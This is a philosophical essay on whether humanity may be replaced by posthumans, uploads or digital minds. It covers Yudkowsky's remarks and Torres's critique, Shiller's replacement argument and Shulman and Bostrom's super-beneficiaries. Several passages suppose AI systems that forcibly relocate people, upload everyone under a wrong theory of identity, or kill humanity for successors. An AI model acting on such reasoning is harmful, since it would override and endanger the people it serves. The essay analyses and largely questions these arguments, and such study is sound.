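The story illustrates the essay *Interpersonal Entanglement*, but it is better evidence than the essay. The essay objects to artificial partners who are not sentient, because romance between two minds is one of the most complicated things humans do, and replacing it with something like a single-player game would make human life simpler. That objection concerns the quality of a life, so it belongs in v. It does not apply to the woman in the cell, who is five minutes old but conscious, frightened and sorry for what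 has happened. Life on Mars is not too easy either, since the settlers will have to rebuild science and technology themselves. Stephen has done quite well by many of the laws of fun. But he does not have Helen, and no improvement to the new woman would turn her into Helen.

Yudkowsky evidently counts this as a loss, since he calls the world a failed utopia. But the AI also moves people by force, separates parents from children and makes Stephen break his promises. Someone who accepted U1 could include freedom, parenthood and fidelity in v and condemn the AI on those grounds. The story would isolate the attachment better if Stephen had chosen freely and had no promises to keep.

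One reader pointed out that Stephen would also lose his female friends and colleagues, whom neither he nor the AI mentions. Another imagined the AI replying that Stephen would not miss those friends if he had never met them, so missing them is sunk cost bias. By that reasoning, his grief for Helen is also a mistake. The reasoning is more likely to be wrong, because loving Helen is not the same as being reluctant to write off an old investment.

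In the story, Stephen is still alive to miss Helen. If the AI had replaced them both, no one would be grieving on Mars, and an AI that considered only the wishes of whoever was left would find nothing wrong. People's attachments to one another protect them from replacement only if the wishes they had beforehand still count after they are gone. Those attachments also give less protection to someone whom nobody loves, unless that person's own wish to live counts too.

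In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky imagines men and women parting for opposite sides of the galaxy and finds it "kind of sad". He would like humankind to stay together, at least as far ahead as he can see, but he can't quite argue that people who don't share this wish should have to go along with it.

### Becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) arrives at a similar future by asking what would be good for people who are already alive. He counts a being as posthuman if its capacity to stay healthy and active, to think, or to feel far exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most current humans.

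He pictures the change as gradual. A sore knee heals and difficult books begin to make sense. Someone who used to watch four hours of television a day takes up the saxophone in a jazz band and starts a novel. At 170 they speak a language descended from English and play a game with their friends that is more fun than anything in their first hundred years.

The person celebrating the 170th birthday might be somebody else, though. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man called Bloggs turning into the composer Haydn. Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, so the change could amount to his death, however good Haydn's life was. Becoming posthuman need not involve such losses. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest when the change is slow, adds abilities without removing old ones, and preserves the person's memories and many of their desires and relationships. It also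 helps if the person chooses each step freely and the change fits their understanding of their own life. He does not insist on every condition, because people survive migration and religious conversion without meeting them all.

The philosopher Walter Glannon objects that memories and intentions could not keep someone the same person for 200 years or more. Bostrom answers that many old people remember their youth well, that better memory would help, and that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries. He also observes that adults remember nothing of infancy, yet nobody concludes that it is bad for a child to grow up.

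An infant has few plans or promises to leave behind, so the comparison may not reassure an adult who has many. Bostrom concedes this with the example of a Mr. Bloggs, whose wife firmly opposes his becoming posthuman. If his deepest commitment is to respect her wishes, the change might be bad for him, even if it made him healthier and wiser.

Bostrom's first thesis would hold even if every posthuman were manufactured after the last human had died. Only the second gives current humans a personal stake in the posthuman future. He expresses this idea more warmly in *Letter from Utopia* (2010), in which a posthuman writes to a human reader as "one of your possible futures" and hopes that the reader will become that posthuman. If successors replaced the reader, the letter's claim would be false, however happy the successors were. But having a personal stake doesn't give current humans a veto, and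 neither thesis settles how much the reader's future counts against the successors' future.

### Protecting a kind of agent

Bostrom had considered what competition could do to posthumans four years before that essay, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines digital minds that can copy themselves, some of which spend part of their resources on pursuits such as humour, love and art, which make their lives worth living but do not help them multiply. Others spend everything on multiplying and gradually take over. In another scenario, uploads hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until the economy is thriving but no longer contains anyone conscious.

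Even a slight disadvantage would be enough. Suppose two kinds of agent start in equal numbers, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it devotes some resources to music and jokes. After 500 years the first kind outnumbers the second by nearly 100 to 1, and after 1,000 years by more than 9,000 to 1.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) compares this kind of pressure to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that outcompeted the original strands in a test tube by shedding whatever it no longer needed for copying. As technology loosens the constraints on bodies and minds, he expects people to be tempted to shed parts of themselves too, and those who refuse may lose out.

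Bostrom's remedy is global coordination. A singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could use taxes and subsidies to offset the disadvantage of the agents who flourish. In the example above, a tax that slowed the faster kind's growth by one percentage point would keep the two kinds equal in number. This would be a good way to prevent the dismal outcomes that worry him and Sotala, but it protects a *kind* of agent rather than individual agents. A singleton could preserve the saxophonist's way of life for a million years by ensuring there were always saxophonists, without protecting this particular one.

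### Uploading and two kinds of pattern

Many of the people in this future would be uploads. The usual proposal is to scan a brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect and respond, then run a computer model in which simulated cells affect one another as the originals did. Most versions of this procedure would destroy the original brain. If the model is accurate, the upload will remember the person's childhood, laugh at the same jokes and love the same people.

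People who welcome uploading usually think that a person is a pattern. The atoms in a body come and go throughout life, but their organisation lasts. Yudkowsky has argued that physics rules out the idea that someone's identity depends on having the original atoms, since one electron is exactly like another. If so, moving a mind from a brain to a computer need not end a life, any more than moving a novel from paper to a disk destroys the novel.

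Critics reply that an upload is only a copy. Suppose the scan does no damage. Anna gets up from the chair, and an upload with all her memories wakes in the computer. If the technician then offered to kill her painlessly, hearing that the upload was doing well would not comfort her much. Yet the upload would be the same if the scan had destroyed her brain. If the upload is not Anna while she is alive, the critics ask, why would her death make it Anna? Bernard Williams raised a similar problem about duplicates in the 1950s.

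A defender of the pattern view can say that Anna's life has branched. Before the scan she could look forward to both futures, but afterwards there are two people with separate experiences, and killing either ends a life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit went further and argued that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, having someone in the future with the right psychological connections to Anna is about as good for her as ordinary survival, whether or not we call that person Anna.

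Other critics hold that a person is a living animal, or that a computer model of a brain would not be conscious. If Anna's upload is conscious but is not Anna, then Anna is dead, though the computer contains a good life. If the upload isn't conscious, Anna is dead and there is no good life either. Asking the upload will not help much, because an accurate copy would sincerely report that it was Anna and that the procedure had gone well. An AI with a mistaken theory of identity could therefore kill everyone by uploading them and receive only favorable reports.

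The word "pattern" can also mean either the pattern of an individual, with Anna's own memories, habits and loves, or the general pattern of a valuable life, which might include friendship, discovery, freedom and continual growth. If a fire threatens the last copy of *Middlemarch*, photographing its pages would save the book, but making sure that people go on writing long novels about provincial life would not.

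In the earlier notation, Anna still counts towards s(w), the number of survivors, after she is scanned and uploaded if the pattern view is right, but not if the copy view is right. The general pattern of a valuable life belongs in v, since any number of strangers could exhibit it. Even if people are patterns and not particular atoms, it does not follow that nothing is lost when other beings with equally good lives take their place. Someone who thinks Anna is a pattern can object to her replacement as firmly as someone who thinks she is an animal.

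This also helps explain why the same writers can reject the replacement of humanity yet welcome a future without human bodies. They expect many of the uploads and posthumans in that future to be people alive now. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay posted to LessWrong in November 2025, describes the forum's culture as driven by "the age-old quest to defeat death". People with that ambition probably don't think that any equally good life could replace one that ended.

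Preserving Anna's pattern must allow it to change, though. A scan in storage preserves every detail, but nobody is living. Fun Theory also requires people to change a great deal. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky imagines a distant self the size of a galaxy, separated from him by thousands of generations of selfhood. He wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow, but he does not claim to want that distant self's life in particular.

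Each step in such a life might be small enough for Anna to survive it, even if the person at the end has nothing in common with her. But Yudkowsky warns in *Growing Up is Hard*, another essay in the series, that the parts of a human brain work properly only together, so someone who keeps enlarging or adjusting them could slowly go insane. A careful AI might prevent that, but it would still need to know which changes Anna could undergo and remain Anna, including changes to her values.

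## Yudkowsky's statement that he would trade humanity for good successors

Yudkowsky hopes for a future in which many of the inhabitants are people alive today who have had time to grow into something greater. In January 2025 he was interviewed on The Trajectory, a series in which Daniel Faggella asks researchers what should come after humanity, and said what he would do if those people could not be there. The episode's title, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, refers to reaching greater intelligence by starting with existing people.

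Yudkowsky said he would accept the sacrifice of every human if it were the only way to get godlike superintelligences and were sure to work, provided that they would care about each other, be aware of the world and have fun. "I would ultimately make that trade-off," he said, but he added that humanity does not face this choice.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, quotes the remark, with one omission, in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 17 October 2025). The essay is a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Torres argues that the two warn of human extinction but do not care whether our species survives.

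Yudkowsky's answer depends on there being no other way to get the superintelligences, on the method working, and on the superintelligences having the qualities he lists. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected value would not insist on a reliable method, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a universe full of good lives can be worth more than eight billion people. Yudkowsky may have stated these conditions just to make the hypothetical precise, but his answer still does not commit him to gambling humanity on successors who might turn out badly.

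### Better organisms, children and a park

Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had debated the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The contents list for MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) has an entry on "species succession" about twenty minutes in. As Torres quotes him, Yudkowsky told Wolfram that he was not worried about a better organism replacing him, but "that the organism won't be better".

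Yudkowsky does not say here what losses he would accept in exchange for good successors. Each human generation replaces the one before it without killing anybody, and a grandparent could say much the same about a gifted grandchild. The remark is good evidence that Yudkowsky cares little about which species someone belongs to, but poor evidence about what he would do to people already alive.

Torres cites two further remarks, identifying their source only as "yet another conversation". In it, Yudkowsky wonders whether it would be ethical for humans to keep having human children once they could have transhuman children with much greater abilities. He compares doing so to deliberately having "a very crippled child". Torres finds the language deeply offensive and calls the outlook an extreme form of eugenics.

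But in the same passage Yudkowsky says he sees "the case for letting an existing person choose" eternal youth and no brain upgrades. He treats existing people differently from people who don't exist yet, which is the difference between U2 and U1. Because people who chose eternal youth would not grow old, *Homo sapiens* might survive even if nobody ever had another human child.

He then asks whether humans in their present form should be around, since they may be "kind of too sad in some ways". He describes a happy future in which "beings of light" have fun in a computing fabric powered by the Sun. He says people may have enough real sentiment to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep it as a park. The sentiment seems to be fondness for the planet, which the beings of light might otherwise take apart.

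Yudkowsky does not say what happens to the humans. By then they might have become the beings of light, moved somewhere else, or died. Torres repeats the line later in the essay without the "maybe" and says that Yudkowsky "callously suggests" it. Even on a charitable reading, the statement fits badly with letting existing people choose, because someone who accepted eternal youth and wanted to spend it on the farm where she grew up would have to leave.

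### Terminal and final extinction

Torres uses two terms to criticize these remarks. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. On Torres's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares oppose only final extinction, and humans matter to them only for as long as it takes to produce "digital space brains".

The term "human extinction" is ambiguous. Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists count our successors as part of humanity, sometimes on condition that they have a moral status comparable to ours. Two people can then agree that human extinction would be terrible even though one wants to preserve our species and the other hopes that something better will take over. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that how people define humanity often depends on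 what they value about humans.

A broad enough definition of humanity has absurd results. Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that, by this definition, an AI that killed everyone would itself count as humanity, so human extinction would not have happened.

The distinction between terminal and final extinction does not quite capture Yudkowsky's position, however. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) counted anything that comes after us as a successor, even an AI that kills everyone and makes paperclips, so someone who opposed only final extinction would not object to that outcome. Torres therefore added normative extinction, in which our successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres's 2023 charge that such writers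 care about final and normative extinction but not terminal extinction comes closer to what Yudkowsky says.

The table applies the 2023 definitions to several futures.

| Future | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone and nothing replaces them | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI kills everyone and makes paperclips | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI kills everyone and creates kind, happy successors | Yes | No | No |
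| Everyone alive chooses to become posthuman | Yes | No | No |
| Humans live alongside new kinds of mind | No | No | No |

The classification is the same whether an AI kills everyone and creates happy successors or everyone alive chooses to become posthuman. But in the earlier notation, s(w), the number of people alive today who go on living, is zero in the first case and eight billion in the second, provided that they survive the change. Terminal extinction concerns a species, and a species can end without anyone dying. It can also continue after everyone alive has been killed, as *Homo sapiens* would if an AI killed everybody and later raised humans from frozen embryos.

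Yudkowsky's acceptance of terminal extinction therefore does not imply that he would let existing people die. One commenter on *Unpicking Extinction*, a LessWrong post that surveys views on extinction, makes the same distinction. The commenter said that if humanity gradually turned into something else, only a taxonomist would call that extinction, but had a hard time imagining their own murderer as a worthy successor.

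### What extinction adds to the deaths

The Faggella statement is harder to excuse in this way, because everyone is sacrificed in the hypothetical. In the paper on superintelligence, Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humans disappear, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, but people disagree about whether the resulting state is also bad.

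Torres describes three positions on human extinction. Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. Further-loss views hold that being extinct is a further loss, for instance because there will be no more people, art or science. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most who accept them agree that killing everyone would be a terrible way to bring it about.

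Suppose each death in a catastrophe adds one unit of badness, and all eight billion people die. An equivalence theorist would count eight billion units. A further-loss theorist might also count the 500 trillion people who, by Carl Sagan's estimate, could live on Earth over the next ten million years. If each of those missing lives counted as much as a death, the state of extinction would be more than 60,000 times as bad as the killing. A pro-extinctionist would subtract some units from the eight billion once nobody was left.

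The views differ most clearly when nobody dies early. In one of Torres's examples, a superintelligence uses sound philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad about this, a further-loss theorist would call it a tragedy, and a pro-extinctionist would welcome it.

Yudkowsky is a further-loss theorist, who thinks that the deaths in human extinction would be terrible and that an empty universe would be a further loss. For him, that further loss is the absence of good lives, which successors could live. In the Faggella hypothetical they do, so the deaths are the only remaining objection to the trade.

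In the health care article, Torres says that if "humanity" means our species, views of this kind belong with pro-extinctionism, since *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world that posthumans ran. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction that people who hold these views may reject. The label also blurs an important difference between Yudkowsky and pro-extinctionists, who think the world would be better without humans. Yudkowsky says he would sacrifice humans if that were the *only* way to get the successors, which suggests that he would rather have both.

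Torres's own position does not protect the species either. Torres accepts an equivalence view, with qualifications. If everyone freely became posthuman, and nobody suffered or died prematurely, an equivalence theorist would have no objection, even though *Homo sapiens* had ended. Yet in the Truthdig essay, Torres urges readers to value our species "as an end in itself". Torres also has some sympathy for humanism, a further-loss view, which may explain this appeal.

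### What Yudkowsky and Soares say in public

On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who ask why humans are worth protecting. One is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it matters what becomes of the long-term future, and also whether anyone kills the humans alive now. They say that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and they call killing everyone in the way of one's vision of the future "supervillain behavior".

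They also say they would instead like humans or their descendants to coexist with beautiful and alien new civilisations. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, but should back off for the foreseeable future. They think a conservative future that locked civilisation into the values of the present century would be dystopian. They are fairly open here about their transhumanism, which Torres accuses them of hiding. Torres's complaint has more force against the printed book, because most of its readers will probably never look at this page.

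"Supervillain behavior" is hard to reconcile with "I would ultimately make that trade-off". The villain described kills people for a vision, and so would Yudkowsky in the hypothetical. He could reply that real villains are never in that position, because they can't know that their successors will be good and they nearly always have some way to proceed without killing everyone. Similarly, a person can believe that torture is monstrous and still admit that they would torture one person to save a million.

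That reply makes the statements logically consistent, but it leaves out the people who would die, whose consent isn't part of the hypothetical. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky was unwilling even to create a sentient superintelligence on his own authority, yet in his answer to Faggella he makes a much larger decision on everyone's behalf.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the issue by denying that anyone has to choose between humans and the long-term future. They call the battle between the two "an illusion", because backing off from superintelligence is the best policy for both. That may well be right about the choices open to people now, but it doesn't show how they would rank the two if the best policy for one were not the best for the other. The Faggella statement shows how Yudkowsky would rank them, at least in one extreme case. Torres attributes the same view to both men but quotes no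 similar statement from Soares.

### Where Torres goes beyond the quotations

Torres writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, but Yudkowsky's own words are "ultimately" and "sacrificing", which people usually use about giving up something they value. Torres also writes that the two authors want to build superintelligence as quickly as possible and just don't think we are ready, which is an odd description of people who want to stop work on it for the foreseeable future.

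The essay's most serious claim is that humans will die out whether or not we can control superintelligence. If we can, Torres predicts that posthumans will come to regard humans as a waste of resources and get rid of them. None of the quotations includes this prediction. Yudkowsky imagines that some present-day humans might choose eternal youth but keep their current brains. The park remark gives Torres some support, but it is a single loose sentence that begins with "maybe".

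Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* suggests that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant choices, such as whether to rescue one child or ten embryos from a burning building. Yudkowsky's answer to a hypothetical isn't a plan to kill anyone, just as saying you would rescue the child isn't a plan to burn embryos.

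The defence is fair, but the answer is still informative. Philosophers ask such questions because a forced choice reveals which of two things a person values more. Torres is right that, in his answer, Yudkowsky valued good successors more than the survival of humanity.

### How much protection is left

Existing people could have absolute protection, so that no gain, however large, would justify killing them. Their protection could instead be strong but not absolute, so that only a very large gain would justify it. Or they could have no protection, so that any improvement would justify it, such as replacing us with successors whose lives are worth 101 where ours are worth 100.

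In the Faggella statement, Yudkowsky accepts trading humanity for good successors, so he does not believe in absolute protection for humans. Someone who did would refuse the trade however good the successors were.

There is reasonable evidence that Yudkowsky gives existing people some protection. He and Soares call their destruction a tragedy "in its own right", which would make little sense if nothing would be lost by replacing them with equally good successors. His remark about letting existing people refuse brain upgrades is harder to discount. He and Soares wrote the "in its own right" phrase to win over the public, but he made the remark in the same conversation that Torres uses against him, where he was not trying to sound reassuring.

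*Unpicking Extinction* provides more evidence by quoting Yudkowsky's challenge to an online accelerationist known as Beff Jezos. Yudkowsky gives an example of a prediction he would regard as a substantive defence of building AI without much caution: AIs of almost any design would value other sentient beings for their own sake and feel wonder at the universe, and humanity's descendants would raise to their own level "all those and only those humans who request to be uplifted". That last condition requires humans to still exist, so that they can make the request or decline to. The successors he discussed with Faggella could meet the other conditions but not this one, so they seem to be what he would settle for rather than what he wants.

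The statements are very weak evidence of how much weight he gives to existing people. Torres cites a longtermist estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If there were that many successors, the trade would be bad only if each of the eight billion people alive today counted for more than 10^48 new lives. Yudkowsky could value one living person as highly as a trillion trillion equally good successors and still accept the trade.

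How much weight people need depends on the resources required to keep them. The figures below are based on the illustrative assumption that the 10^58 lives are spread evenly over 10^20 stars.

| How existing people survive | New lives given up for each person kept |
|---|---|
| As uploads among the successors | About 1 |
| With the solar system reserved for them | About 10^28 |
| With no successors at all | About 10^48 |

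If uploading preserves a person, giving even the slightest extra weight to existing people would be enough to keep everyone as an upload, because an existing person's life would take up no more room than a new one and be just as good. People who want to stay on Earth in their own bodies need far more resources. On these figures, they are safe only if each of them counts for more than 10^28 newcomers, which is more than almost anyone would claim for a stranger.

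Yudkowsky has made sparing humans sound like a much smaller sacrifice. According to the *Transcript* of a question session that followed his interview on the podcast Bankless, he agreed that an AI would need to care about us only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us, although he thought that getting it to care even that much was as hard as getting it to care completely. One solar system in 10^20 is a tiny fraction. But an AI that added up lives, as U1 and U2 do, would weigh the solar system's eight billion present inhabitants against 10^38 possible people. A small amount of concern would protect those inhabitants if it took the form of a reserved share of the universe, because a growing number of possible successors would not outweigh that share.

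## A new population that flourishes more than humans do

Yudkowsky told Faggella that he would give up humanity for good successors if there were no other way to get them. Humans and successors could probably both exist, but they would compete for matter and energy. Suppose engineers learn to build digital minds, computer systems with experiences of their own. Suppose also that these minds score higher than humans on every item of a complex account of the good. They discover more, have closer friends, face better challenges, and are freer and happier. The objections to hedonium don't apply to them. But every human who remains uses resources that a digital mind could use to flourish more than the human does.

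Someone can think a world full of such minds would be better and still hold that nobody may bring it about by killing people, preventing births or persuading people to stop having children.

### The replacement argument

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once such minds are possible, humans should arrange their own extinction to make room for them. With the claims about outcomes placed before the claims about action, the argument goes roughly like this:

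1. It will be possible to make digital minds whose lives go much better than human lives.
2. The resources that support a human life would support at least one of these better lives.
3. How good a world is depends only on how well the lives in it go, whoever lives them.
4. So a world that gives its resources to the new minds is better than one that keeps some for humans.
5. People have strong moral reason to make the future much better when the cost to themselves is comparatively small.
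6. Humans could make way for the new minds at a comparatively small cost, for instance by having fewer and fewer children.
7. So humans have strong moral reason to make way.

Nothing here requires total utilitarianism. If one better-off successor takes the place of each human, the average rises along with the total.

Shiller supports premise 5 by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for a small gain now if later generations would have much worse lives as a result, even though the policy also changes which people will be born. He sees no good way to accept a duty not to make the future worse but deny a duty to make it better, since either way the choice determines who will exist. But someone who cares about the human line can agree with him about the climate and still reject replacement, because cutting emissions does not end the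 line. Shiller regards attachment to the human line as a bias like favouring one's own sex or race. That judgment is hasty, because a mother's attachment to her child is also partial and few people want her to correct it.

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Such theories are relevant to premise 1 but do not settle whether premise 3 is true.

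| Theory of well-being | Premise 1: new minds could live much better | Premise 3: only well-being counts, whoever has it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Accepts | Open |
| Preference satisfaction | Accepts, if preferences are easy to satisfy | Open, though it counts people's wish to survive |
| Objective list | Accepts, unless the list includes being human or natural | Open |
| Flourishing as one's own kind of being | Accepts "as well"; "much better" is unclear | Open |

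A longer and subtler account of the good therefore only makes the engineers' design problem harder. The function U2 blocks the argument at premise 3 because it gives extra weight to people alive today.

### How digital minds could exceed humans

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) go through the theories in turn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Robert Nozick's earlier term was "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone to it.

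If pleasure is what matters, humans are poorly designed. Appetite limits how much they can enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures. Evolution may also have made the worst human pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much. Engineers could build minds that felt pleasures as strong as the worst pains, and felt them much more of the time than humans do.

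If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, a designer could give a mind a preference that is trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Even if only reasonable preferences count, as some philosophers hold, digital minds could want love, knowledge and company as humans do, and get them in virtual reality with few resources. It is harder to make sense of a mind that wants things a thousand times as strongly as a human does. In the standard theory of utility, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices, so we cannot detect such a difference from its choices alone.

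Objective-list theories, which include goods such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue, are closest to Yudkowsky's view. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have far more of these goods too. A digital mind could start life knowing a great deal about ethics and never do wrong, and it could pursue very intricate projects without losing interest. They suggest that friendship might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared past, which designers could reassemble "in a maximally efficient form". If this list leaves something out, as anyone who believes in the complexity of value will suspect, a careful designer would add it, and the resulting minds would be better friends than humans are.

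They are less confident about the Aristotelian idea that flourishing means realising one's nature. A digital mind could do this at least as well as a human, but it isn't clear what it would mean to do it a thousand times better.

Premise 2, about resources, is plausible on all of these theories. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could instead support 120 months of digital life, by running ten digital minds for a year. Upgrading existing people, the approach taken in Fun Theory, might avoid this tradeoff. But Shulman and Bostrom expect upgrading to take more resources than building new minds, and they warn that radical changes might destroy a person's identity. Shiller makes a similar point about human bodies, which nobody designed to be easy to fix.

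The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* raises a difficulty for theories that don't tie well-being to experience. If knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, systems that feel nothing could have these goods in abundance. But few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker in which they wrote a great novel that nobody ever consciously read. This is a good reason for premise 1 to require that the new population be conscious, but not that it be human.

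A post on the EA Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper does not distinguish between one being that outweighs a human and many beings that collectively outweigh humans. Experts seem to expect the second, at least at first. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, probably including a disproportionate number who take the subject seriously. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone creates them by 2100. They thought digital minds together might have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. Most doubted that individual digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would matter much within ten years, and they disagreed about whether digital lives would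 be good on balance.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals and personality, so his figures don't estimate well-being. Limits on copying would reduce the danger to humans if it comes from the number of digital minds, but not if it comes from a single being whose claims outweigh everyone else's.

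### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom treat creating super-beneficiaries separately from living with them afterwards. Before they exist, a person can argue, with the philosopher Jan Narveson, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, there is no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to if they would harm existing people. Once they exist, this argument no longer works, because they are existing people too. Recalculating U2 a year after the launch, with "alive today" meaning alive on that day, would give each digital mind the same weight λ as each human. Concern for existing people is therefore a much better reason not to build such minds than to favour humans once those minds are running.

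At that point, Shulman and Bostrom say, a simple utilitarian would give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They don't recommend this. They compare three options: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By total utilitarian standards, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as the second option. From an ordinary human point of view, they say, it may be at least 90% as desirable as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the future astronomically rich.

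The utilitarian figure is correct if value rises in proportion to resources. The human figure depends on how quickly extra resources stop adding much value for humans. If the value of the future to humans rose with the square root of their resources, a ten-thousandth of the resources would give them only a hundredth of the value. For them to get more than 90%, value must nearly stop rising as resources grow. Suppose the value of r units is r/(1+r), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and that the future holds a million units. A ten-thousandth is then 100 units, which gives humans a value of 0.99.

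People with larger ambitions would lose more. In Yudkowsky's scheme of continual growth, every tenfold increase in matter allows another 350 years of improvement. Humans with only a ten-thousandth of the matter would lose four of those periods, the last and best 1,400 years out of about 28,000. They would keep the other 95% of the time.

The division would also have to last. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it, much as people today still support white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They worry that engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent might be wrong. Parents who engineered a child's genes for this purpose would face strong criticism, though a digital mind may have no natural starting point that its designers could leave unchanged.

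A ten-thousandth of a galactic civilisation would be ample for everyone alive, even though the fraction is small. But the share is for humans, and the figures would be the same if it went to new humans instead of the people alive now.

### Arguments that do not depend on adding up pleasure

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, think a reader who isn't a utilitarian would be mistaken to feel safe from all this. They review three books on the moral claims of animals and machines, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, and find that each contains arguments with radical implications but ends with moderate advice.

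They begin with insects, which number about 10^19. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects together have more than a thousand times the capacity of humanity. AI could outweigh humanity in the same way, even if we were much less certain about what it feels. They ask whether Sebo's principles would allow a world in which humans live modestly as janitors on a planet covered with server farms, where there is a 1% chance that the servers contain a hundred trillion blissful minds. The expected number of happy minds is a trillion, or about 125 for every person alive now. Someone who went by expected numbers would therefore have humanity maintain machines that were 99% likely to feel nothing.

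The argument can also start from the qualities that people think make humans special. If humans rank above other animals because they are more rational, social, emotionally deep and artistically accomplished, then beings with more of these qualities should apparently rank above humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that we might have a duty to bring such beings into existence, "after which we can bow out". One could reply that humans have passed a threshold above which further excellence earns no higher status. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient that the threshold would fall just below us.

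The case for the threshold is stronger than they acknowledge. Equal rights among humans already seem to depend on a threshold, since hardly anyone thinks a brilliant and sociable person has a stronger right to life than a dull and solitary one. If rights work like this, no superior being may kill a human to make room for itself. But digital minds would pass the same threshold, which would give them equal votes and equal claims to a basic income, and there could be a great many of them.

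Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue only that if certain common principles are right, humanity should lose much of its priority. They take no position on whether to accept that result or give up the principles. Their review therefore makes it harder to dismiss the replacement argument as peculiar to utilitarianism, but it does not show that the argument is sound.

### Whether variety keeps a place for humans

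The best reply consistent with judging worlds impartially is that variety matters. Even if each new life is better than each human life, a universe without human lives might be missing something. If so, premise 3 is false, because the value of a universe depends on the mix of lives in it as well as on how well each life goes.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, builds a theory around this idea. It compares possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby, but each further similar experience adds less light, and each point has a maximum brightness. On this view, the best world is the one that lights up the wheel most fully. A billion copies of the single best life would not be the best world, because they would leave most of the wheel dark.

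A small calculation shows how much this might help humans. Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Using r units for human lives produces √r units of value, and using r units for any new kind of life produces 3√r. A new kind produces three times as much value as humans do from the same resources, but the more resources any kind already has, the less value another unit adds.

With one new kind, the best division is where a small extra amount of resources would add the same value whether it went to humans or to the new kind. If humans have h units and the new kind has n, that means 1/(2√h) = 3/(2√n), so n = 9h. Humans get 10 units and the new kind gets 90. With 100 new kinds, each gets nine times as much as humans, so humans get 1/901 of the resources, or about 0.11%.

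Now replace √r by ln(1+r), which also grows more and more slowly.

| Value from humans and from each new kind | Humans' share against one new kind | Humans' share against 100 new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| √r and 3√r | 10 units | 0.11 units |
| ln(1+r) and 3 ln(1+r) | 24.5 units | Nothing |

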